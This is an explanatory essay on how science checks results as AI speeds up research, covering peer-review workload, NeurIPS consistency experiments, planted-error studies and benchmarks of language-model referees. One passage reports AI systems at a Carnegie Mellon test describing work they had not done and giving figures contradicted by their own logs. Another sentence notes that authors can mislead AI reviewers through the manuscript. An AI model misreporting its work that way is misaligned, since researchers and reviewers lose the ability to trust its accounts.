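# How science can verify results and reach consensus when AI outpaces human researchers

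## How science settles what is true, and why speed strains it

Verification is any process that gives other people good grounds to accept or reject a result. Specialists review a manuscript before a journal publishes it, other laboratories repeat an experiment, mathematicians check a proof line by line, and over the years a field comes to rely on a finding or stops using it. In *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, Cory-Wright says these methods all test a claim against theory, evidence, experiments, simulations or formal reasoning, and he treats that testing as what separates a promising idea from a discovery. Most of this work takes trained people's time, which worked while trained people also had to produce the results. AI systems now produce hypotheses, analyses and whole papers too. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of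 text to write prose, code and mathematics. In some fields, their output is growing faster than anyone can check it.

### From announcement to accepted knowledge

A recent finding about antibiotic resistance shows how science usually settles what is true. Phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, have a head, which holds their DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and lets the DNA in. Bacteria harbour parasitic DNA that travels by exploiting phages, and some of it spreads resistance genes. In 2023, according to Innovation News Network's *'Pirate' bacteriophages uncover new way to fight drug-resistant infections*, a team at Imperial College London discovered a kind of this parasitic DNA that builds its own heads but no tails, the cf-PICI (capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal island). A head cannot infect bacteria without a tail, yet identical cf-PICIs turned up in unrelated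 species of bacteria. The microbiologist José Penadés and his colleagues spent years working out how they got there. They concluded that cf-PICIs take tails from phages, sometimes phages of a quite different species, forming hybrid particles that can enter new hosts.

The authors check their own results first, in this case through years of laboratory work that nobody outside the team saw. The team then posted a preprint, a manuscript made public before peer review, titled *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage inducible chromosomal island mobilization*. In peer review, independent specialists, called referees, assess a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. The paper by Lingchen He and colleagues (2025) passed peer review at *Cell*, which published it in November 2025.

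The next check is repetition, which takes two forms. Replication means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. For example, another laboratory would mix its own cf-PICIs and phages and look for the same hybrid particles. Reproduction means re-running the original analysis with the same data and code. This takes less work than replication but is often impossible because the data and code are unavailable. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share data and code; in 93% of cases, they did not.

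Other researchers also test a result, less formally, by using it. The review article *Mobile Genetic Elements as Key Drivers of Bacterial Evolution and Adaptation* already treats cf-PICIs as shaping bacterial communities, and Imperial College London's *Broad range infective particles for DNA delivery across bacterial species* presents them as a platform for particles that kill chosen strains. If the explanation of the tails were wrong, people trying to build such particles would be among the first to notice. The last step is inclusion in textbooks, which record scientific consensus, the broad agreement that specialists in a field reach by assessing the evidence themselves. A finding from 2025 has hardly had time to get that far.

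### Four questions that the steps answer

People tend to conflate four questions about a result: whether it is correct, whether it shows what its authors claim, whether anyone understands it, and whether specialists accept it. The answer can be yes to some and no to others.

Authors' own checks and replication test whether a result is correct. Referees spend much of their effort on a separate question, whether the evidence supports the claim. An experiment could flawlessly show tails being exchanged in a flask and still not show that the exchange spreads resistance in hospitals. Good prose used to be a weak sign of good research, because careful writing went with careful work. Google DeepMind's essay *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) cites James Wilsdon and Geraint Rees for the point that writing quality no longer separates good proposals from bad ones.

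A result can hold up even when nobody understands why. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the old Earth-centred model of the planets, which predicted their motions very accurately because astronomers kept adding small corrective circles. The Sun-centred model won because it explained the same motions far more simply. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, mathematicians are now organising to extract a readable proof from a computer-verified one that nobody yet understands.

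Specialists usually accept a claim when the evidence supports it, though they can accept it too early or too late. Narayanan and Kapoor note that before plate tectonics, geologists wrongly agreed that mountains formed because the Earth was cooling. New work also has to be read before it can persuade anyone, and there are only so many readers.

### Why checking falls behind

A laboratory can produce more hypotheses and drafts with AI by buying more computation and running it in parallel, but checking them takes cell cultures, patients, instrument time and expert reading. Cory-Wright argues that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate as AI-generated ideas. Software can check a fully formal proof at machine speed, but this does not work for most of science. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven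 Scientific Discovery* that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to reason from, and that quantum mechanics and gravity are not consistent with each other.

Even a small gap between how fast results arrive and how fast a field can check them adds up over time. A field that can check 1,000 results a year but receives 3,000 leaves 2,000 unchecked each year, so after three years 6,000 are waiting. If the field checks them in order of arrival, a result that comes in then waits six years. In general, with *a* arrivals and *c* checks a year, the queue after *t* years holds (*a* − *c*)*t* results, and a new result waits (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* years. In the example, the wait grows by two years each year.

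Extra checking capacity that arrives late does not quickly clear the backlog. Suppose that after those three years the field triples its checking to 3,000 results a year. The backlog stops growing, but it stays at 6,000, and every new result still waits two years. Even at 4,000 a year, the field would need another six years to clear it. Real fields also don't check results in order. Researchers pick the ones that interest them and pass over the rest, so much of the backlog will never be checked, though others may cite it anyway.

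There is some survey evidence that such backlogs are forming. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini model and surveyed more than 600 scientists for *AI in Science*, a project of Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI, most of which went into more research. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved downstream in the past two years, to steps such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their stock of untested hypotheses had grown. The team recruited through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be over-represented. Codreanu also told Hall that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking AI output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

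Narayanan and Kapoor think the imbalance is older than AI. The yearly number of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, on the measures they collect, held steady or slowed. They compare speeding up production to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. They put part of the blame on limited attention: a scientist can read only so many papers, and when there are too many, readers fall back on work that is already famous. They concede that the measures of progress are rough. One of them, based on citation patterns, does not count AlphaFold, DeepMind's widely used program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as disruptive.

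### Conjecture machines

DeepMind's essay, which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that this imbalance extends across most of science. The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a process of conjectures and refutations. AI agents are language-model systems that pursue a goal by planning steps, using software tools and correcting themselves as they go. According to the essay, they have made conjectures abundant and easy to produce, but refutations "remain physical and institutional", and therefore slow. The essay applies the same argument to the search for the best solution to a problem. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, generates many candidate programs, keeps those that score highest and uses them to create new ones. When the candidates are catalysts, a chemist still has to make and measure the top-scoring material to find out whether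 it works. The essay makes exceptions for mathematics and computer science, where a computer can do much of the checking. In other fields, even a fully automated laboratory may have to wait for cells to grow.

Their leading example is the cf-PICI puzzle. In 2024, before his team had published its answer, Penadés put the problem to Co-Scientist, a DeepMind agent built on Gemini. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how one group of agents generates hypotheses, others criticise them, a tournament of simulated debates ranks them, and a further agent refines the better ones. Within two days Penadés had five ranked explanations, with the hijacking of tails at the top. He emailed Google to ask whether it had seen his files, which it had not.

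Co-Scientist was fast, but comparing its two days with most of a decade, DeepMind's figure for the team's work, somewhat overstates its advantage. The cf-PICIs were only described in 2023, so the longer period presumably includes the research that led up to them. He and colleagues cite earlier work showing that cf-PICIs make their own heads and need only tails to move, which left less to work out. Co-Scientist could also draw on web searches, papers and databases, according to Imperial College London's *'Microbial piracy' uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections*. It still had to rank the right idea above the alternatives, and it did.

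The design of the test supports DeepMind's thesis better than the headline does. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025), in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, chose a question with a known but unpublished answer because validating a new AI hypothesis can take decades. They could check the AI's answer quickly because the experiments had already been done. Some of its other suggestions opened new lines of research in their laboratories, which require more experiments.

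The Co-Scientist team ran into the same limit when it looked for existing drugs that might treat cancer. The system searched 2,300 approved drugs across 34 cancer types, or 78,200 possible pairs. For acute myeloid leukaemia, the team passed 30 top-ranked candidates to oncologists, who chose an initial five to test on cell lines. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues call large-scale experimental validation "infeasible" and describe the cell tests as a viability check that cannot replace preclinical and clinical study.

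### Whether AI speeds up checking too

The same systems can also check results, which shortens the queue of unchecked work if they do it well enough. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, had Anthropic's model Claude reproduce results from one of his papers in about 20 minutes, work that had taken him weeks to code, according to NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?*. In medicine, a team under Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave language models reports of clinical trials with deliberately planted errors. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the best model found 96% of the errors, compared with 27% for human referees in a 2008 study. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, since nobody had told those referees to list every error and many may have stopped at the first fatal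 one. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* makes the more optimistic argument that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers altogether. AI researchers could presumably referee papers as well as write them.

How much this helps depends on how much of a check is desk work and how much is lab work. Suppose, for illustration, that checking one result takes one week of reading and reanalysis and eleven weeks at the bench. If AI cuts the desk work to almost nothing, the field's capacity rises by about 9%, from 1,000 results a year to roughly 1,090, while 3,000 new results still arrive each year. If the proportions were reversed, capacity would rise about twelvefold, and a backlog of 6,000 would disappear in eight months. So far, almost all the evidence for faster checking comes from desk work on code, calculations and manuscripts. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford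 who builds virtual laboratories, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are still fairly limited, "mostly some chemistry", and that animal work is much harder.

### What AI systems do by themselves in late 2026

Most scientists still use AI as an assistant. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's scientific messages, and that scientists follow up on the output after about one request in three.

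Agents can do much more when people let them. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes how 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies with code and data, reviewed one another and founded a journal. People chose the topics, set the budgets and supplied the hardware, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most of the experiments used small open language models so that anyone could check a result by running the code. Two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with recent human preprints without knowing which were which, and *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports the scores. The agents' papers scored higher on experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10 against 7.00) and on how well the evidence supported the claims (9.32 against 7.23). The human preprints scored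 slightly higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). People also had to sort through the agents' output afterwards to find what deserved attention.

In a test at Carnegie Mellon University, ten specialists from US national laboratories set 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine leading AI systems each wrote a paper on every problem. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of the 135 papers had integrity defects and none met all the specialists' criteria. According to Inc. Russia, the most common defect was describing work that the systems had not done. Some papers gave figures that the systems' own logs contradicted, which a referee with only the manuscript would have had little chance of catching. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and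 also competed, producing the most papers without integrity defects, 11 of its 15. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality about two thirds of the time.

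## How much human referees can check, and how well

A referee usually sees only the manuscript and whatever data or code the authors attach, and so has to judge the research from the authors' own account of it. Journal editors read the paper before referees do. At *Organization Science*, a management journal, a managing editor checks for plagiarism, then a deputy editor and a senior editor decide in turn whether to send the paper to referees. Either of them can reject it without review, which is called a desk rejection. Otherwise, referees write reports and recommend a decision, and an editor makes it.

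Computer science conferences publish papers much as journals do, but they handle all submissions at once, against a deadline. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the 2021 referee form from NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences. Each referee summarised the paper, assessed its originality, quality, clarity and significance, scored it from 1 to 10, and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only referees who chose 5 declared that they had carefully checked the mathematics and other details, while those who chose 3, "fairly confident", declared that they had not.

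### What reviewing costs

Most figures for how long a review takes come from asking referees. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) collected surveys that put it at 8.5 hours (2008), 6 hours (2009) and 5 hours (2016), but people tend to overstate how long they work. In a trial at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, referees took just under two hours per manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*.

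Graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the refereeing, almost always unpaid, according to Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026). Most of them learn it by trial and error. The load is very uneven. The average referee completes about five reviews a year, according to a figure Aczel and colleagues obtained from Publons, a service that records reviews. But the 120 researchers surveyed in *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) averaged between 25 and 32 a year, about two thirds of them for conferences. They declined requests from journals far more often than from conferences.

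Aczel and colleagues estimated how much time referees worldwide spent reviewing in 2020. They started from the 4.7 million journal articles that one large database lists for that year. They assumed that journals accept 55% of the papers they send to referees, and that an accepted paper takes three reviews and a rejected one two. This gives 21.8 million reviews. At six hours per review, the total is about 130 million hours, or 28 hours for every article published. They equate this with almost 15,000 years, counting 24 hours of work a day. At 2,000 working hours a year, it equals about 65,000 people working full time.

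The number of reviews is based on industry assumptions, and the hours are based on memory. If each review took two hours, as in the *BMJ* trial, the total would fall to 44 million hours. *Lowering the Cost of Diamond Open Access Journals* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that uses four hours per review and values the labour at about $6 billion.

### How fast the load is growing

NeurIPS received 1,678 submissions in 2014, 9,122 in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, an 18-fold rise in twelve years. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) estimates that three two-hour reviews for each paper submitted in 2026 take about 184,000 expert hours, or 92 years of one researcher's work. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions from 75,000 authors, about double the previous year's number of submissions. According to Verma,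 AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people to cope.

Conferences can grow because they recruit referees from the same community that writes the papers. The number of referees can grow as fast as submissions if each person writes about as many papers as before. Even without AI, submissions can grow faster. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* (2026) reports that submissions to ASE, a software engineering conference, rose from 408 to 1,136 between 2020 and 2025 while the committee grew from 148 to 326, so each member's load went from about 8 papers to more than 10. AI tools could increase the load further by letting the same people write more. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of three preprint servers, including arXiv, in which authors who adopted AI posted 36% more preprints than those who did not.

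Gartenberg and her co-authors, who are editors at *Organization Science*, analysed all 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 referee reports that the journal handled between January 2021 and February 2026. They used a program called Pangram to estimate how much of each text AI had written, though it cannot detect AI used for coding or analysis. Submissions rose 42% between two consecutive 23-month periods, the first starting in January 2022. The editors call the first period "before ChatGPT", but about half of it came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the 42% may understate the change. Submissions with little or no AI text fell over the same years, and AI-assisted ones more than made up the difference. By February 2026 most abstracts contained some AI text.

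Since the release of ChatGPT, the editors have desk-rejected 70% of the papers whose abstracts scored above 70% AI, compared with 44% of those below 15%. They invited authors to revise 3.2% of the first group and 11.9% of the second. Papers that scored between 15% and 30% did as well as those below 15%. When the editors compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer predicted the decision, so AI may not have caused the poor results. The gap may be mostly because authors who send in weaker work use more AI text. AI use also grew faster at universities that had earlier raised their output in journals on an influential ranking list, which fits the editors' view that pressure to publish drives much of the increase.

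The journal kept each editor's load roughly stable by adding editors, going from six to eleven deputy editors and from about 30 to 60 active senior editors. Some deputies now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. Over 30% of referee reports contain AI-written text, so some of the checking is no longer done entirely by humans.

### Two committees, one paper

Two experiments at NeurIPS measured how much a paper's outcome depends on who reviews it. In the first, in 2014, the organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two committees that did not see each other's reports. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the experiment, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that 166 papers completed it. Both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101, but they disagreed on the other 43, about 26%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

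In 2021, seven years later, the organisers repeated the test with 882 papers and got almost the same result, although submissions had grown fivefold. The two committees disagreed on 23.0% of the papers, and each would have rejected about half of those the other accepted. If both had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that reviewing had not become noisier as the conference grew, which suggests that a field can recruit thousands of new referees without making its decisions less consistent.

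Committees become less consistent when they are more selective. The organisers used the committees' notes on which decisions were borderline to work out how the two lists would have differed under a stricter or looser standard. The last column gives the figure for a lottery.

| Share of papers accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same figure under a lottery |
|---|---|---|
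| 3.1% (highlighted papers only) | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| 22.7% (the actual rate) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

A conference whose submissions triple while its programme stays the same size therefore moves up this table, towards the lottery.

Most of the disagreement concerned merit. In the 2021 experiment, a paper that only one committee accepted was still accepted unless someone had found a fatal flaw. The organisers rejected four of the 203 split papers for this reason, and in two more cases the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal. Senior members who had handled split papers told the organisers in 48% of their answers that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In worse cases, one committee noticed an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed.

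Cortes and Lawrence traced the 2014 disagreement to the referees' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of the quality that all referees perceive in the paper, the referee's general harshness or generosity, and the referee's personal opinion of the paper. After they removed the effect of harshness or generosity, perceived quality and personal opinion accounted for almost equal shares of the remaining variation (1.28 and 1.27 in their units). They also warn that agreement would not prove much, because two committees that both chose papers by the length of the reference list would agree perfectly and still choose badly.

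### Errors planted on purpose

Researchers have tested whether referees notice mistakes by putting known errors into manuscripts and counting how many the referees reported. The share of real errors that a checker finds is called its recall. In the best-known experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method, to 607 referees at the *BMJ*. On average the referees found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a recall of about 30%. Training some of the referees, face to face or with a self-taught package, made little difference. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar recall for controlled trials generally, between a quarter and a third.

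Referees who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, so stopping at the first fatal error cannot explain all the misses. The error referees caught most often was biased randomisation, a fault in the way a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others.

Referees also miss a lot in real manuscripts. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of published randomised trials in which referees had identified only a fifth of the gaps in reporting. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* compares the usual review process with early-career researchers who had never refereed a trial, but who had an online checklist and a short training module. Both groups judged whether trial reports were adequate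 on nine points, across 119 manuscripts. The usual process was right on an average of 5.03 points, where random guessing would average 4.5, and the early-career researchers averaged 6.39. So inexperienced referees can do well when they know what to look for, at least on points a checklist can cover.

### What acceptance tells a reader

A simple model shows how much acceptance should raise a reader's confidence that a paper is sound. Suppose a flawed paper contains one fatal error, each referee independently has a 30% chance of catching it, and any referee who catches it gets the paper rejected. Suppose also that sound and flawed papers otherwise fare alike. Three referees all miss the error with probability 0.7³, or about 34%. In general, if each of *n* referees catches the error with probability *r*, acceptance multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 1/(1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is about 2.9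 here.

The share of accepted papers that are sound depends heavily on the base rate, the share of claims that are true before anyone tests them. If half of all submissions are sound, about 74% of accepted papers are sound. If an increase in weak papers lowers the base rate to 20%, that figure falls to 42%, even though the referees work just as carefully. The random disagreement over merit at NeurIPS does not change these figures, because it affects sound and flawed papers alike. But real referees share blind spots, so three of them catch fewer errors than the calculation assumes. The calculation also assumes that errors are visible in the manuscript, which was not true of some of the AI-written papers at Carnegie Mellon.

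Journals seldom correct the record afterwards. They retract at most a few papers in every thousand, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*.

Defenders of peer review reply that nobody designed it to certify truth, and that referees help editors choose papers and authors improve them, while replication and use decide what is true. Its history supports them. As Gartenberg and colleagues note, *Nature* did not require outside review of every submitted article until 1973, and *The Lancet* followed in 1976, so much of modern science relied on replication and use alone. Drummond Rennie, deputy editor of the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, once remarked that if peer review were a drug, it would never reach the market. *Keep calm and carry on* quotes him as a critic, but his remark counts against peer review only if its purpose is to eliminate error.

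There is good evidence that referees can recognise weak work. Cortes and Lawrence followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Higher scores predicted more citations among the 680 rejected papers they traced to other outlets, but not among the accepted papers. Citations are a poor measure of truth, but the pattern suggests that referees are better at telling bad papers from passable ones than good papers from excellent ones. Recognising bad papers may be the more useful skill when submissions multiply.

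The defence is weaker for people who rely on a journal's acceptance of a paper. Universities count papers in listed journals when they promote staff, and a doctor or official without the training to judge a study may have little else to rely on. They treat acceptance as a certificate, although it means only that a few specialists, each spending a few hours, saw no decisive reason to refuse the paper.

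### Attempts to lighten the load

Journals have long used desk rejection to protect referees, though it shifts the work to editors. Of the 4,715 papers that *Organization Science* received after the release of ChatGPT, editors rejected 2,240 (48%) before any referee saw them.

Some organisations have tried to limit submissions. In 2025 CVPR, a large computer vision conference, capped each author at 25 papers, which affects only the most prolific, and began rejecting the papers of authors who neglected their own reviewing. In October of that year arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them, which leaves the checking to their referees. The 2026 IJCAI conference on AI set a fee of $100 for any paper whose authors had another submission there. Aczel and colleagues estimate that American referees' time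 is worth $69 an hour, so three two-hour reviews are worth about $415, and the fee covers about a quarter of that.

Requiring authors to review would in principle supply enough reviewers. AAAI sent 22,977 papers to review in 2026. Three human reviews of each would come to about 69,000, less than one for each of the conference's 75,000 authors. But many of those authors are beginners, and a paper needs a reviewer who knows its subject. *Towards A Sustainable Future for Peer Review in Software Engineering* proposes training newcomers and rewarding good reviewers, and the checklist experiment gives some reason to think that training could work if it is specific enough.

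*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* proposes keeping submissions open but spending less time on most of them. An initial screen would pass 80% of papers. Twenty people would then each spend six minutes sorting a paper from a short summary, and only the best 30% of all submissions would get three full reviews. Average refereeing time would fall from 6 hours per submission to 3.4, which would have saved NeurIPS about 80,000 hours in 2026. Nobody has yet measured the saving in practice, and if each sort took twelve minutes, it would shrink to about 31,000 hours. Growth in submissions could also soon outweigh it. ICLR expects more than 60,000 submissions for 2027, and refereeing that many under the new design would take about 204,000 hours, more than NeurIPS needed in 2026 under the old one.

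## Language models as referees, and AI checking AI

A language model can review a manuscript in minutes, which would save referees a great deal of work if its reports were good enough. For its 2026 conference, AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers it sent to review one clearly labelled AI report alongside at least two human ones. The system produced all the AI reports in less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, compared with about $415 for three human reviews at Aczel and colleagues' hourly rate.

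### How an AI review system works

In the simplest version, someone gives a model the paper and asks for a referee report. The model writes the report, including any score the prompt asks for, by producing text that fits what came before. No formula adds up the strengths and weaknesses, so the score depends on the model's training and the wording of the prompt. In one experiment, Verma built the prompts from a conference's reviewer guidelines and asked for scores from 1 to 5 on nine criteria.

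*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AAAI system reviews a paper in stages. Software first converts the PDF into plain text with the equations marked up, and the model, which Verma identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5, receives both versions. The model then goes through the paper five times, with separate prompts for its framing of the problem, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. Each pass also receives the results of the earlier ones. The model can run Python code to test calculations when checking experiments and correctness, and it can search the web for related published work when judging significance. It drafts a review from the results of the five passes, criticises the draft for unsupported claims and rewrites it. Another automated check flags possible problems, such as clues to the authors' identities, for a person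 to inspect. The organisers had the system give no scores or recommendations, so people still made every decision.

Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides up the paper instead. One agent cuts it into segments and decides how much computation each one gets, other agents check one segment each with the full paper for context, and a last agent merges their reports and uses web searches to remove invented references. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* that checking a hard proof takes so much intermediate reasoning that a single run can exhaust the model's capacity. Running the model many times and pooling the results finds more errors but also produces more false alarms. If each run lists ten issues and has a 10% chance of including a critical one, someone has to check about 100 issues from ten runs to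 find a critical one.

### Agreement with human referees

In an early large comparison, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 comment on full papers and counted how many of its points human referees had also made. According to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the overlap averaged 30.9% for papers in Nature journals and 39.2% for papers at ICLR, a large machine learning conference, comparable to the overlap between two human referees. Of 308 researchers in the same study, 57.4% found the AI feedback helpful, and 82.4% preferred it to at least some human reviews.

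Overlap does not show whether the criticisms are correct. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of the criticisms, and GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the rest from the same manuscripts. The scientists also picked the best and worst human referee for each paper. They rated 92% of the best referee's criticisms as correct, 79% of the worst referee's and between 82% and 86% of each model's. But the models' correct criticisms tended to matter more. The share of criticisms that were correct, highly significant and well supported was 60% for GPT-5.2, 48% for the best human and 36% for the worst. The other two models were level with the best human.

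The overlap between AI and human reviewers was similar to the earlier result. A single AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human referee's criticisms, and a second human raised 25.8%. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were not raised by any human referee, and the scientists rated 82% of those as correct.

This comparison may overstate how well the models did. The prompt limited them to five criticisms a paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, including minor ones. A human referee who had to keep only the five strongest points would probably also score better, though Kim, Yoon and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar for AI. Two scientists who rated the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time. All 82 papers eventually appeared in these journals, so the study cannot show whether the models would have stopped a bad one.

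Human referees often disagree about a paper, so a model that disagrees with them is not necessarily worse. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) ran AI reviewers on 60 ICLR 2026 submissions. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none, AI and human scores correlated at 0.15, while AI scores correlated with each other at 0.49. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human referees. Authors can also mislead AI reviewers through the manuscript itself, so a high AI score is weak evidence of good science.

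Baumann and colleagues also tested whether scores from human or AI-written reviews better predicted the conference's decisions, using 8,015 papers that had received both. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for AI scores. Part of this gap may exist because ICLR papers received about four reviews each, mostly human, so the human averages usually rested on more reviews.

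Results vary a lot between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores for 50 ICLR papers correlated with the average human score at 0.62, and another's at about zero. The 0.62 figure is not directly comparable with 0.15, because averaging several referees' scores cancels out some of their individual quirks. Verma had six OpenAI models review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. Four accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds, whereas the conference had accepted under a quarter. A model this lenient would be useless for making decisions on its own, but if it ranked the papers sensibly, an editor could still use it by accepting only the top quarter.

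The AAAI pilot produced no scores to compare, so its organisers surveyed participants and received 5,834 responses. Respondents rated reviews from −2 to 2 on nine criteria, and AI reviews did better than human reviews on six. The AI reviews' largest advantage was in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), and their largest disadvantage was overemphasising minor issues (0.38 points). Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found something a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their view of the paper. Respondents knew which reviews came from the AI, and because they chose whether to answer, enthusiasts and opponents may both be over-represented. Baumann and colleagues cite another survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI-generated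 reviews.

A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 tested a more modest use, in which AI commented on the human reviews. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, assigned about half of 44,831 reviews to a system that pointed out vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. Only the referee and the conference chairs saw this feedback, and referees could ignore it. Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Some reviews in the feedback group received none, mostly because they needed none. Even if referees revised none of those, the revision rate for the whole group was 22%, so the feedback raised it by at least 13 percentage points. The revised reviews were about 80 words longer, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them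 clearer and more informative than the originals. The trial did not measure whether the conference made better decisions.

### How many errors AI reviewers find

*The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper about AI-driven science, reports that current AI detects 21% of errors in manuscripts. The figure comes from the SPOT benchmark, which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They collected 83 papers from 2024 onwards containing 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. They then tested ten models from early 2025 on finding these errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1%, followed by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.1%. The other eight found 6% or less. So the 21% is the best result among ten models that companies have since replaced several times.

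The same test measured precision, the share of reported problems that are real. For o3 it was 6.1%, or about one known error in every 16 reports. At ten minutes a report, a person would need almost three hours to reach one real error. The marking was strict, because a model had to name the exact location and any report not on the list of known errors counted as false. Measuring precision without such a list takes a lot of work, because people have to check every report, as researchers did with 316 reports for *To Err Is Human* (2025).

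Jayaram and colleagues later tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and PAT on the 29 equation and proof errors in SPOT's mathematics and computer science papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%) in a single run, and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier 21% recall, because the test left out the duplicated images, on which o3 failed completely, and the grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The newer model may also have seen some of the retraction notices in training. Jayaram and colleagues do not report PAT's precision on this test.

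Other benchmarks plant errors in sound papers so that the model cannot have read about the errors beforehand. Biswas and colleagues inserted 783 weaknesses, from false calculations to overstated significance, into papers from AAAI's 2025 conference. A single prompt found 43% of them, and the full AAAI system found 64%. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers. The errors ranged from a wrong sign in a minor term to a physically impossible equation. Twelve systems reviewed the papers, including the team's own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, checks equations with algebra software and numbers with code, and checks claims about other papers against those papers. The table gives the percentage of astrophysics errors that some of the systems found. The long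 prompt contained Skepthical's full instructions, and the short one was a single sentence asking for a journal referee's report.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 |
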